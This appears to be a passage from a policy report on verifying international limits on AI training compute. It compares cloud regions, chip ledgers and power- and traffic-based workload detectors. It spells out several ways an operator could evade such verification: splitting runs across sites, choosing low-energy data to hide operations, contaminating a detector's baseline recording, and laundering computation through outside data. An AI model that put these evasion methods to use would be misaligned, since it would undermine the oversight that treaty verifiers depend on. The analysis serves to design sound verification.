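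This reply is convincing for the largest sites but weaker for smaller ones. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, yet 100 MW of IT power can support about 44,000 GB300 chips, or 110,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips and have no obvious cooling fans outside. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, the best public list, covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The group concentrates on large, recent sites and isn't trying to find every one, so a government with its own satellites and spies should do better.

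A campus declaration should also include more than megawatts, as the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests. If the operator lists the site's maximum power, the types of chip and the number of each, the verifier can check from outside whether the three are consistent. Inspectors would still have to count building by building to find a shortfall of 10,000 chips, but they could start with the campuses whose cooling equipment is far too large for the chips listed.

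## Cloud regions and cloud providers

Cloud providers rent computing time to remote customers and group their data centers into regions. A meter at the edge of a campus can't show who is using the chips, but a provider knows whom it bills. If the region were the accounting unit, a provider would file one declaration for everything it runs in an area such as northern Virginia.

Existing proposals and rules don't use the cloud region as an accounting unit. The case for doing so has to draw on what they expect of cloud providers, which already collect much of the information a verifier would want.

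### Regions and availability zones

The three largest US providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They divide most of their regions into availability zones, which are separate enough that a power cut or network fault in one should not stop the others. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists 123 zones in 39 regions.

A zone can be one building or several. AWS and Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* both define it as one or more data centers, without setting a maximum. A Google zone can be smaller than a building. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* lists four regions (Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal) where three zones share one or two data centers, though Google is expanding these regions.

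AWS places its zones many kilometers apart but all within 100 km of each other, and Microsoft's are usually within 100 km too. Sites at most 100 km apart can be spread over 7,900 square kilometers, about three times the area of Luxembourg.

Zone names don't reliably identify places. AWS used to shuffle the letters between accounts so that the zone ending in "a" wouldn't fill up first if every customer picked it. In its oldest regions, accounts opened before November 2025 each have their own mapping, so us-east-1a may be a different place for different customers. AWS also gives every zone a fixed ID, but lists the location of use1-az1 only as Virginia. Azure numbers its zones differently for different subscriptions. Google describes zones and regions as "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources" and leases some of its data centers from other companies.

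A verifier could get around the naming problem, because the provider knows which buildings are in which zone. Google already lists all its cloud data center locations in a security certificate. An agreement could require a similar list with street addresses and a date.

### A job that changes buildings

Suppose a customer rents 250 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,000 chips, in one zone of a region. It trains a model for ten days, saves a copy of it and gives the servers back. The next morning it rents 250 servers in another zone 40 km away, loads the copy and trains for ten more days on the chips already there.

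If a cloud customer splits a ten-day training run evenly between two buildings in the same region, using 2,000 H100s in each at 40 percent of peak speed, each building performs about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Accounting by building would show two runs below the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, although the full run is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regional account would show one customer using 960,000 chip-hours.

If a customer doesn't choose a zone for a resource, Azure may put it in any zone in the region.

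Reserved capacity can change hands just as easily. With AWS's *MoveCapacityReservationInstances* command, a customer can shift unused capacity between two of its own reservations if both are for the same type of machine in the same zone. Customers can also share reserved clusters with other accounts, as AWS's *New Sharing and Targeting Capabilities for EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2025) describes. A parent company could therefore reserve 2,000 chips and let a subsidiary's account use half of them. The chips would stay in their racks, and only the provider's records would show the change. (This depends on the product. AWS doesn't let customers move or split its Capacity Blocks, which are reservations for a fixed period.)

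### What the provider knows

The best reason to account for compute by region is that only the provider can link a customer to all the machines the customer used, in every building, hour by hour. The provider already keeps these records because it charges for the time. Customers complain if it bills them for chips they didn't use, and outside auditors examine its revenue. A region also has a single operator, which comes close to the single custodian that the NRC's guide requires for nuclear material.

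*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers a regulatory role as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules, for example by cutting off a customer who breaks them. The paper argues that providers can do much of this without reading anyone's code or data. They could use information they mostly have already to estimate how much computation a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference.

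That proposal is for regulating developers, and it mostly assumes that the provider will cooperate with the regulator. Under an international agreement, however, the provider may be helping its government cheat, so later work on verification relies less on the provider's honesty. Cankaya's network taps, for example, would let a verifier check an operator's account of its work against independent records of the traffic.

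Financial audits offer limited protection. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 960,000 chip-hours in the example cost $1.9 million. Auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and an error of $1.9 million is far too small to do that at a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales. The provider's own work also may not produce an invoice. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all train their own models, so some of the largest training runs have no outside customer who could dispute the bill.

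A provider's view of its customers is also incomplete. A developer that rents 2,000 chips from each of three providers looks like a medium-sized customer to each of them. It could also rent through a reseller or open accounts in the names of several companies. Providers can deal with resellers and multiple accounts by checking who owns and controls their customers, but someone has to combine records from different providers to notice that a developer is renting from several of them.

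### Country caps and vetted providers

Governments have applied their rules to countries, providers and customers. The most ambitious attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025. It would have capped most countries outside a group of close US allies at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027.

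BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824.

Providers that passed a security review could apply for separate authorizations to build beyond the country cap. The broadest authorization allowed a provider to place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of the capped countries. Enforcing these limits would have required a national account for ordinary buyers and a worldwide account for each vetted provider. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents didn't count toward the cap, so the national account would have left them out. Thirty buyers with one such order each could have doubled a country's allowance.

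None of this came into use. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that ended the framework, took effect on November 19, 2026. It mostly concerns who the customer is.

BIS had decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, clarified that exporters do need a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is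 located elsewhere. But the export rules didn't stop a data center in Malaysia from renting the same chips to that company.

Under the new rule, exporters need a license if they know that the chips are for a data center that will directly or indirectly give a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, which include China. Data centers have to check who owns and controls their customers, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having a subsidiary in Singapore sign the contract.

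Another law firm's alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or a little over four of NVIDIA's GB200 racks. A data center that passes the threshold after it has received its chips also needs a license. Data centers that were already providing this much compute before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

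The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer is running as well as who the customer is, because a company that rents 5,000 chips to recommend videos could train a language model on them at night.

The rule also restricts exports by destination. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the parties meet reporting requirements.

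For remote access, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes two data centers 83 km apart that customers can already use as one cluster. If an overseas provider had a similar pair and rented 400 H100s at each site to the same Chinese company, the total of 800 would be over the threshold.

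A cloud region seems to fit this description, since fast networks connect its zones and many services keep copies of their data in several of them. The rule may therefore have created something close to a regional account without using the term. It is less clear how far one set of linked data centers extends. Google balances some internal services across regions, so on a literal reading, much of its worldwide network could count as a single set.

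Morrison Foerster considers the aggregation of sites a key issue for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing power that serves the affected customers. A boundary based on links is therefore easy to change. Two data centers that each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company exceed the threshold only if they are linked, although the customer has 1,400 chips either way.

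### Testing the region as a balance area

A cloud provider draws a region's boundary on its service map and can change it. AWS plans to add a zone in Maryland to its Virginia region. It also offers Local Zones, which extend a region to another city. The one in Los Angeles belongs to the Oregon region, more than 1,000 km away. AWS also installs its hardware in customers' buildings through a product called Outposts, so the verifier would need a rule about whether those racks count toward the region.

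A provider could exploit such changes. Suppose region A is 500 chips short, and the provider has 500 in a small building in neighboring region B. It could show inspectors the building as part of region A on Monday and as part of region B on Thursday, and both counts would appear correct. Inspectors would catch this if they compared serial numbers between regions or required a fixed list of buildings for each region.

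A harder problem is that a region has no physical edge. A verifier can put cameras on a building's loading bay, but there is no fence or gate around the land between zones. A rack trucked from one zone to another stays in the regional account while it is on a public road, so if it fails to arrive, the account will not show the loss until the next full count. Satellite images show buildings but not which region they belong to, and location pings may not be precise enough to distinguish two zones.

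A cloud region does very badly on containment by the IAEA's criteria. It does better on confidentiality because a regional total reveals little about any one building, but that lack of detail also makes a loss hard to trace.

Many of the chips that matter most are also outside any cloud provider's regions. SpaceXAI, for example, built Colossus 2 for itself, although other companies now use part of it. A verifier could treat SpaceXAI as a provider for that part, but SpaceXAI owns and uses the rest itself, so there is no rental record to check. There would also be no rental record for a cluster that a government builds for its own military, which may be the cluster inspectors most want to find under a treaty between rivals.

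### Combining provider records with a physical count

These objections are strong if the regional account is the only one, but a verifier could use it alongside a physical account. Inspectors would count the chips in each building, and the provider would report how the chips are used across the whole region. The IAEA's rule on combining areas at distinct sites is a precedent for the regional account.

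Suppose a provider declares 100,000 chips in six buildings. In a 30-day month, the chips have 72 million chip-hours available, which the provider reports as follows.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Rented to customers | 48 |
| Provider's own work | 17 |
| Idle | 5 |
| Under repair | 2 |
| Total | 72 |

The total is right, but that proves little, because the provider supplied both the number of chips and the hours. The physical count gives the verifier an independent figure. If inspectors find 104,000 chips, then 74.9 million chip-hours were available, and the provider has to explain the 2.9 million missing from the total.

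The records also make the physical count more useful. Inspectors in one building can't tell that a customer trained there for ten days and then continued elsewhere, but they can check that the building has the 2,000 chips listed in the provider's usage record. The verifier can then ask a sample of customers to confirm what they rented. Customers under the same government as the provider might lie for it, so confirmations from foreign customers would be stronger evidence.

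The idle hours are the hardest entry to check. Five million chip-hours equals about 6,900 chips running all month. If they were H100s secretly training a model at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the draft treaty's cap. The work would not appear on any customer's invoice, and every chip would still be in its declared building.

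## What can be balanced when computation is not conserved

If 100 kg of uranium or 100 chips leave a store, they must be somewhere else, and inspectors can look for them. Inspectors can't track computation this way, because a chip produces it continuously and none of it stays in the building to be counted. A chip that sat idle for an hour looks the same the next morning as one that spent the hour on a secret training run.

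Two chips of the same type can also do very different amounts of work in an hour. An H100 can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour at its 16-bit peak, but real work never quite reaches that rate. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the peak that goes into operations the AI model needs. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

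A verifier therefore needs two ledgers. The first tracks the stock of chips, and chips missing from a count are a true counterpart of material unaccounted for. The second tracks the flow of computation by comparing what the chips could have computed in a month with the work that the operator declared and the verifier confirmed. Even an honest operator will have a large gap in this second ledger, and a recount can't close it because the verifier has only the records and measurements made at the time.

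Chip-hours come closest to a conserved quantity, since a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month however it uses them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* bases a verification method on this. A data center's operator would keep a registry of what its chips did, the verifier would check the entries, and the operator would then argue that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

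That standard is demanding because a training run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours at 40 percent MFU, which is 1 percent of the site's monthly chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to confirm more than 99 percent of those monthly hours.

Uranium enrichment may be a closer nuclear parallel than uranium accounting. Engineers measure centrifuge output in separative work units, which accumulate over time much as a chip's FLOP do. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But enrichment leaves a product and depleted waste, and inspectors can weigh and sample both to calculate how much separative work went into them. A training run leaves a file that fits on a few drives, and inspectors can't tell from its size how long the training took.

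### Three kinds of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call checking the use ledger "compute accounting". The verifier estimates how much the known chips were used and tests whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. The paper describes three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips. All three need a separate check that the declared work happened, for example by re-running parts of it on computers that both sides trust.

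| Option | Total to be explained | Amount that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU) |
| B: infer operations from power | Hardware operations, estimated from measurements | Declared operations × an allowance for recomputation |
| C: match signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours with the physical pattern of a verified workload |

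### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

Option A needs the least equipment. Meters on the power supply to each server can establish how many hours the chips were active, and the rest is arithmetic. Take 100,000 H100s that train one model for 30 days at 40 percent MFU:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 2.592 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The operator declares this figure, and the verifier confirms that the training took place. At 40 percent MFU, the training would have taken all 72 million chip-hours. At 45 percent, it would have taken 64 million, leaving 8 million unexplained. In those hours the chips could have done another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 times the draft treaty's cap.

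The verifier can't tell from these numbers whether the engineers managed only 40 percent, or managed 45 percent, finished early and used about the last three days for something else.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high MFU, so that a cheat can't gain hours by being more efficient than expected. But an honest operator at 40 percent would then have 8 million chip-hours to explain, and could attribute them only to mediocre software. They suggest basing the assumed MFU on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, and helping the operator reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer some technology, but only a limited amount, since training runs commonly reached about half of the theoretical peak when they wrote.

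The same error matters more at a site that mostly serves customers, where utilization can be low. Suppose the declared work ran at 10 percent MFU and the verifier can't rule out 15 percent. A third of the month, or 24 million chip-hours, is then unexplained. Training uses chips more efficiently than serving does, so a cheat who trained at 40 percent MFU during those hours would get 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

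The peak speed in the formula may also need checking. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip vendor could collude with an operator from the same country and understate what its chips can do. The verifier could compare the chips with reference chips, or take one apart layer by layer and scan it.

### Inferring operations from power

Energy is conserved, and every operation uses some. Option B tries to exploit this by measuring the chips' power draw and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The verifier then compares the result with the declared operations.

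The comparison has to allow for operations that the hardware performs but the model doesn't strictly need. During training, a chip runs data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how to adjust it. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. MFU excludes this recomputation, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes it.

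The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four. For a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the hardware would perform 1.33 × 10²⁶. An operator who claimed this extra computation but stored the intermediate results instead of recomputing them would have 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP available for other work.

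The verifier could cap the allowance for recomputation or, at the strictest, forbid it. Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient, so a verifier that imposes one can't reasonably assume that training ran at the best possible MFU. Serving a finished model normally involves no recomputation, so the power method is easier to apply there.

A bigger difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured from 0.8 picojoules for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. Even if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation can use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others.

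A cheat can use that range by running the declared work on numbers that take less energy to process. This saves up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, while a hidden 8-bit operation adds as little as 0.51. The energy saved on each declared operation can therefore power two hidden ones, and the meter shows the same reading as an honest run on numbers that take more energy.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, under both limits, a power reading can fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast. This worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity, close to the 40 percent in the example, because more declared work would leave less time for hidden work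 and less declared work would account for less of the electricity.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that real schedules might never reach, so they also built an actual attack. They matched honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy, and the best cheating run hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for a verifier with only a meter and a check on precision lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

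The upper bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips and also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble the measured language model computations rather than multiplication by zeros, and to 0.059 if the lowest idle power readings, which came from a cold chip, are ruled out. But nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and without that speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1.

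Even 0.059 would be too much for the draft treaty, because that share of what 100,000 H100s can do in 30 days is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the cap. This assumes the figure for one A100 also holds for a whole site of newer chips, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a facility open. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power feed would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, so the estimate would probably be worse.

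### Matching physical signatures

Option C uses chip-hours instead of estimating operations. Each kind of work has a characteristic pattern of power use or data traffic over time, and the verifier counts the chip-hours whose pattern matches work it has verified. Any other active hours need an explanation. The method would fail if an operator could finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that is.

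In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying workloads by power use was probably difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible with temporary access to the operator's code. Small-scale experiments in 2026 have gone better than that assessment suggested.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, once per second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator controls the software that reads these counters, so the method also needs tamper-proof hardware to guarantee the readings.

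A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on language models the classifier had not been trained on. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier still detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth, which hides small model updates among decoy inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. A rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent.

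In both experiments, the classifier learned from examples of training. The closest test of option C is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), in which the detector learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, typically within three seconds.

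The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier is recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of the hardest disguise, in which training and inference share the chip. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the detector with known training that closely resembles permitted work. Kimpson compares this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare a weapon with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

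Kimpson used one small model on one chip. An operator with hundreds of different workloads would have to let the verifier record them all. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson likens it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

### From accuracy to accounting

The rate of 97 or 98 percent is not comparable to the 99 percent of chip-hours that the verifier has to confirm, because the two figures measure different things. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. If the 100,000 H100s spent the month only serving customers and the same error rate applied, the classifier would label 2.2 million chip-hours as training, enough for three times the treaty's cap.

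False alarms from individual chips would also overwhelm the verifier. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too little data for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier should probably ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that raise them together for days. A large training run should produce that pattern, but a small one might not.

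One meter for the whole site would avoid the flood of alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter could detect. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. In the simulation, a detector that followed this rhythm found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without training. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. After a full day, the detector still missed 13 percent of runs disguised this way, but the operator needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

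None of this comes from a real data center, and other work with a regular cycle can set off the detector. Batteries could also smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the meter. A more basic limitation for accounting is that the simulated training always made up at least a fifth of the AI load, while a run at the treaty's cap, spread over a month, would take up about 1 percent of the example site.

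Network traffic could provide signatures too. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that the volume of traffic between chips can be calculated before a run starts, from the model's architecture and how developers split it across chips. The traffic also switches on and off at regular intervals. A verifier could compare the calculated volume with what a network tap records.

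*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps and hashed records much like those around Cankaya's monitored pods, but on every cable out of a data center. The aim is to stop the results of secret work from leaving the site. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random demands for the original data would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the misreporting. Neither work measures how reliably traffic would distinguish declared from undeclared computation.

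### How the error grows with the unit

An error of 5 percentage points in MFU is the same fraction of capacity at every site, but the draft treaty's cap is fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, so whether the error matters depends on the size of the accounting unit. The table uses this cap and a 30-day balance.

| Size of unit, in H100-equivalents | Work at 40 percent MFU | Error of 5 points | Error as a multiple of the cap |
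|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (one GB200 rack) | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 130 |

The error reaches the cap at about 7,800 H100-equivalents, which is a small building or part of a large hall. An error of 5 points out of 40 is 12.5 percent of the work done, about 40 times the error the IAEA expects at a uranium fuel plant.

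A longer period has the same effect as a larger unit. A unit of 1,000 H100s is well below the cap after one month, but a cheat could save a partly trained model, continue training it in the next month's unexplained hours, and pass the cap in about eight months. Closing the books more often doesn't prevent this if the error is the same every time.

Whether dividing a large site into small units helps the verifier depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s becomes 100 units of 1,000, each with an error of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error grows only with the square root of the number of units. It is then 10 times one unit's error, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just above the cap. If all the units share the same error, the total is 100 times one unit's error, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for the undivided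 site.

Most of the important errors are probably shared, because the units contain the same model of chip and run the same software, and the verifier assumes the same MFU for each. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on other A100s of the same type, the limits differed by only 2 to 3 percent. An incorrect assumption about one chip is therefore likely to be incorrect for all of them. A cheat can also create a shared error deliberately by running every rack slightly more efficiently than declared.

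Separate accounts can even make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. In the same time, the first can perform 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It then swaps the jobs, completes 200 operations of each, and keeps half of the results secret. Each server's account looks fine by itself, but a verifier who looked at both would ask why the operator had given each server the job it was slower at.

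Small units are still useful for measurement. A rack meter doesn't measure the cooling plant's power, so the verifier has less to subtract and starts with a smaller error. Baker and colleagues note that metering single chips may require a new component between each chip and its power supply, in thousands of places, while a few standard meters can cover a whole data center. The rack or the hall looks like a reasonable compromise. But when the verifier adds up the readings, it should treat their errors as shared unless it has evidence that they are independent.

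A large accounting unit can make the rhythm of training easier to detect. Kimpson and colleagues expect the signal from synchronized chips to grow in proportion to the number of chips, while fluctuations from the chips' separate power controllers grow roughly with the square root of that number. A big training run should therefore stand out from that noise more clearly at a whole site's meter than at a single chip's.

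### A record that travels with the model

If trusted hardware counted operations as they happened, the verifier would not have to infer them from outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes one design in which secure processors log the operations that many chips contribute to one workload. Computation is not conserved, but the log would partly make up for that by keeping a record of the work that went into a model. For a million separate sources, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

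Its weak point is data from outside. An operator could do part of the training on uncounted chips and bring in the results disguised as ordinary training data, which the paper calls FLOP "laundering". The log could record the amount of incoming data and its cryptographic fingerprint, so that a verifier could ask about it later. The paper also considers forcing operators to delay incoming data. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hamper chips that secretly work in parallel, but preventing an operator from continuing one large job in another might take a delay of months, which few businesses would accept for their data.

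### Limiting ownership instead of use

Some agreements would need only a chip ledger, not a use ledger. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on the total computing power that a state or company may own. The verifier would need declarations of ownership and a way to detect hidden clusters, but wouldn't have to know what any chip was doing.

Such a cap restricts chips for medical research as much as chips for a prohibited model, and it permits any use of the chips below the limit. A company allowed 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month without breaking the rule.

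## Training runs and workloads that cross the boundary

A use ledger covers the work done inside one accounting unit, but a large training run can use chips in several. If work can pass between units without the verifier seeing the transfer, each unit's ledger may show a modest amount of training while the whole run breaks the rules.

Cameras and serial numbers are good for detecting when chips are trucked to another site, but an operator can move a training job using only a network connection. The operator saves a copy of the half-trained model, sends it to another site and resumes training there. For a model with a trillion parameters, the copy and the training software's record of recent adjustments might take up 14 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second carries in about 19 minutes. After the transfer, the two sites don't need to communicate again. If a job runs at several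 sites at once, however, they have to keep exchanging results until the run ends.

Developers also divide work by stage. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as workloads with different requirements. One site could generate text for a month for another site to train on. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which would take about 0.12 gigabits per second to transfer over the month. The first site would look as if it were serving customers. An agreement has to specify whether the computation used to generate that text counts toward the training run.

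### Multi-site training in practice

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites in 2023. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that Google put one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and synchronized the groups within and across data centers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, the models trained across sites included Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest version. Lockwood also reports that OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

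Microsoft has gone furthest in describing a permanent arrangement for running one job across several sites. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft completed the Wisconsin site by June 2026, as ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reports. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft built the sites so far apart because it could not get enough land and power in one place.

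A dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber connects Microsoft's AI sites. Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive who put its capacity at up to 400 terabits per second in 2025. Inside a Fairwater site, each chip can exchange data with others at 800 gigabits per second, so 500 chips could use all of the long-distance network's capacity.

Google published larger numbers in April 2026. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write that the company can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. For NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, the figures are 80,000 and 960,000. These are design limits, not the sizes of finished runs. A run on a million TPUs would need at least eight data centers, even with 134,000 chips in each, so under building accounts no single declaration would cover more than about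 a seventh of it.

Smaller companies can buy the same arrangement. WhiteFibre rents out two data centers 83 km apart as one cluster, connected by 12 strands of dark fiber (cable already in the ground but unused), as Lagonsin reports. NVIDIA sells networking equipment for this purpose, and writes in *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* that once a training program outgrows one data center, the network "has to stop being a site boundary".

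### Synchronized and low-communication training

In ordinary synchronized training, all copies of a model average their adjustments and start the next step together, so one slow link delays every chip.

Distance alone does little harm when copies of a model average their results once every few seconds, because a signal crosses 1,100 km of fiber in about 5.5 milliseconds. That delay would matter a lot for the partial results that chips within one copy exchange many times per step, so developers usually keep at least one complete copy at each site. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports an NVIDIA demonstration in which data centers 1,000 km apart trained a model with 340 billion parameters without a meaningful loss of performance.

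Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the last exchange and sends the result to a coordinator.
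4. The coordinator averages the movements and uses them to update the shared model.
5. The sites receive the new version and start again.

With M sites, the average movement Δ and the new shared model are

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_site)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

where θ stands for the parameters. OuterOpt is a second optimizer, which also takes account of the direction of earlier rounds. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and four sites move it to 0.54, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.51. The average movement is 0.03 upward, so plain averaging would give 0.53. The outer optimizer may go a little further if previous rounds pushed the same way.

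Later versions of DiLoCo remove most of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model one fragment at a time while training continues. The newest version lets sites run at different speeds, and the coordinator combines updates from whichever sites are ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tests it on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model of 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens across eight separate groups of chips, averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, against 70.1 percent for synchronized training.

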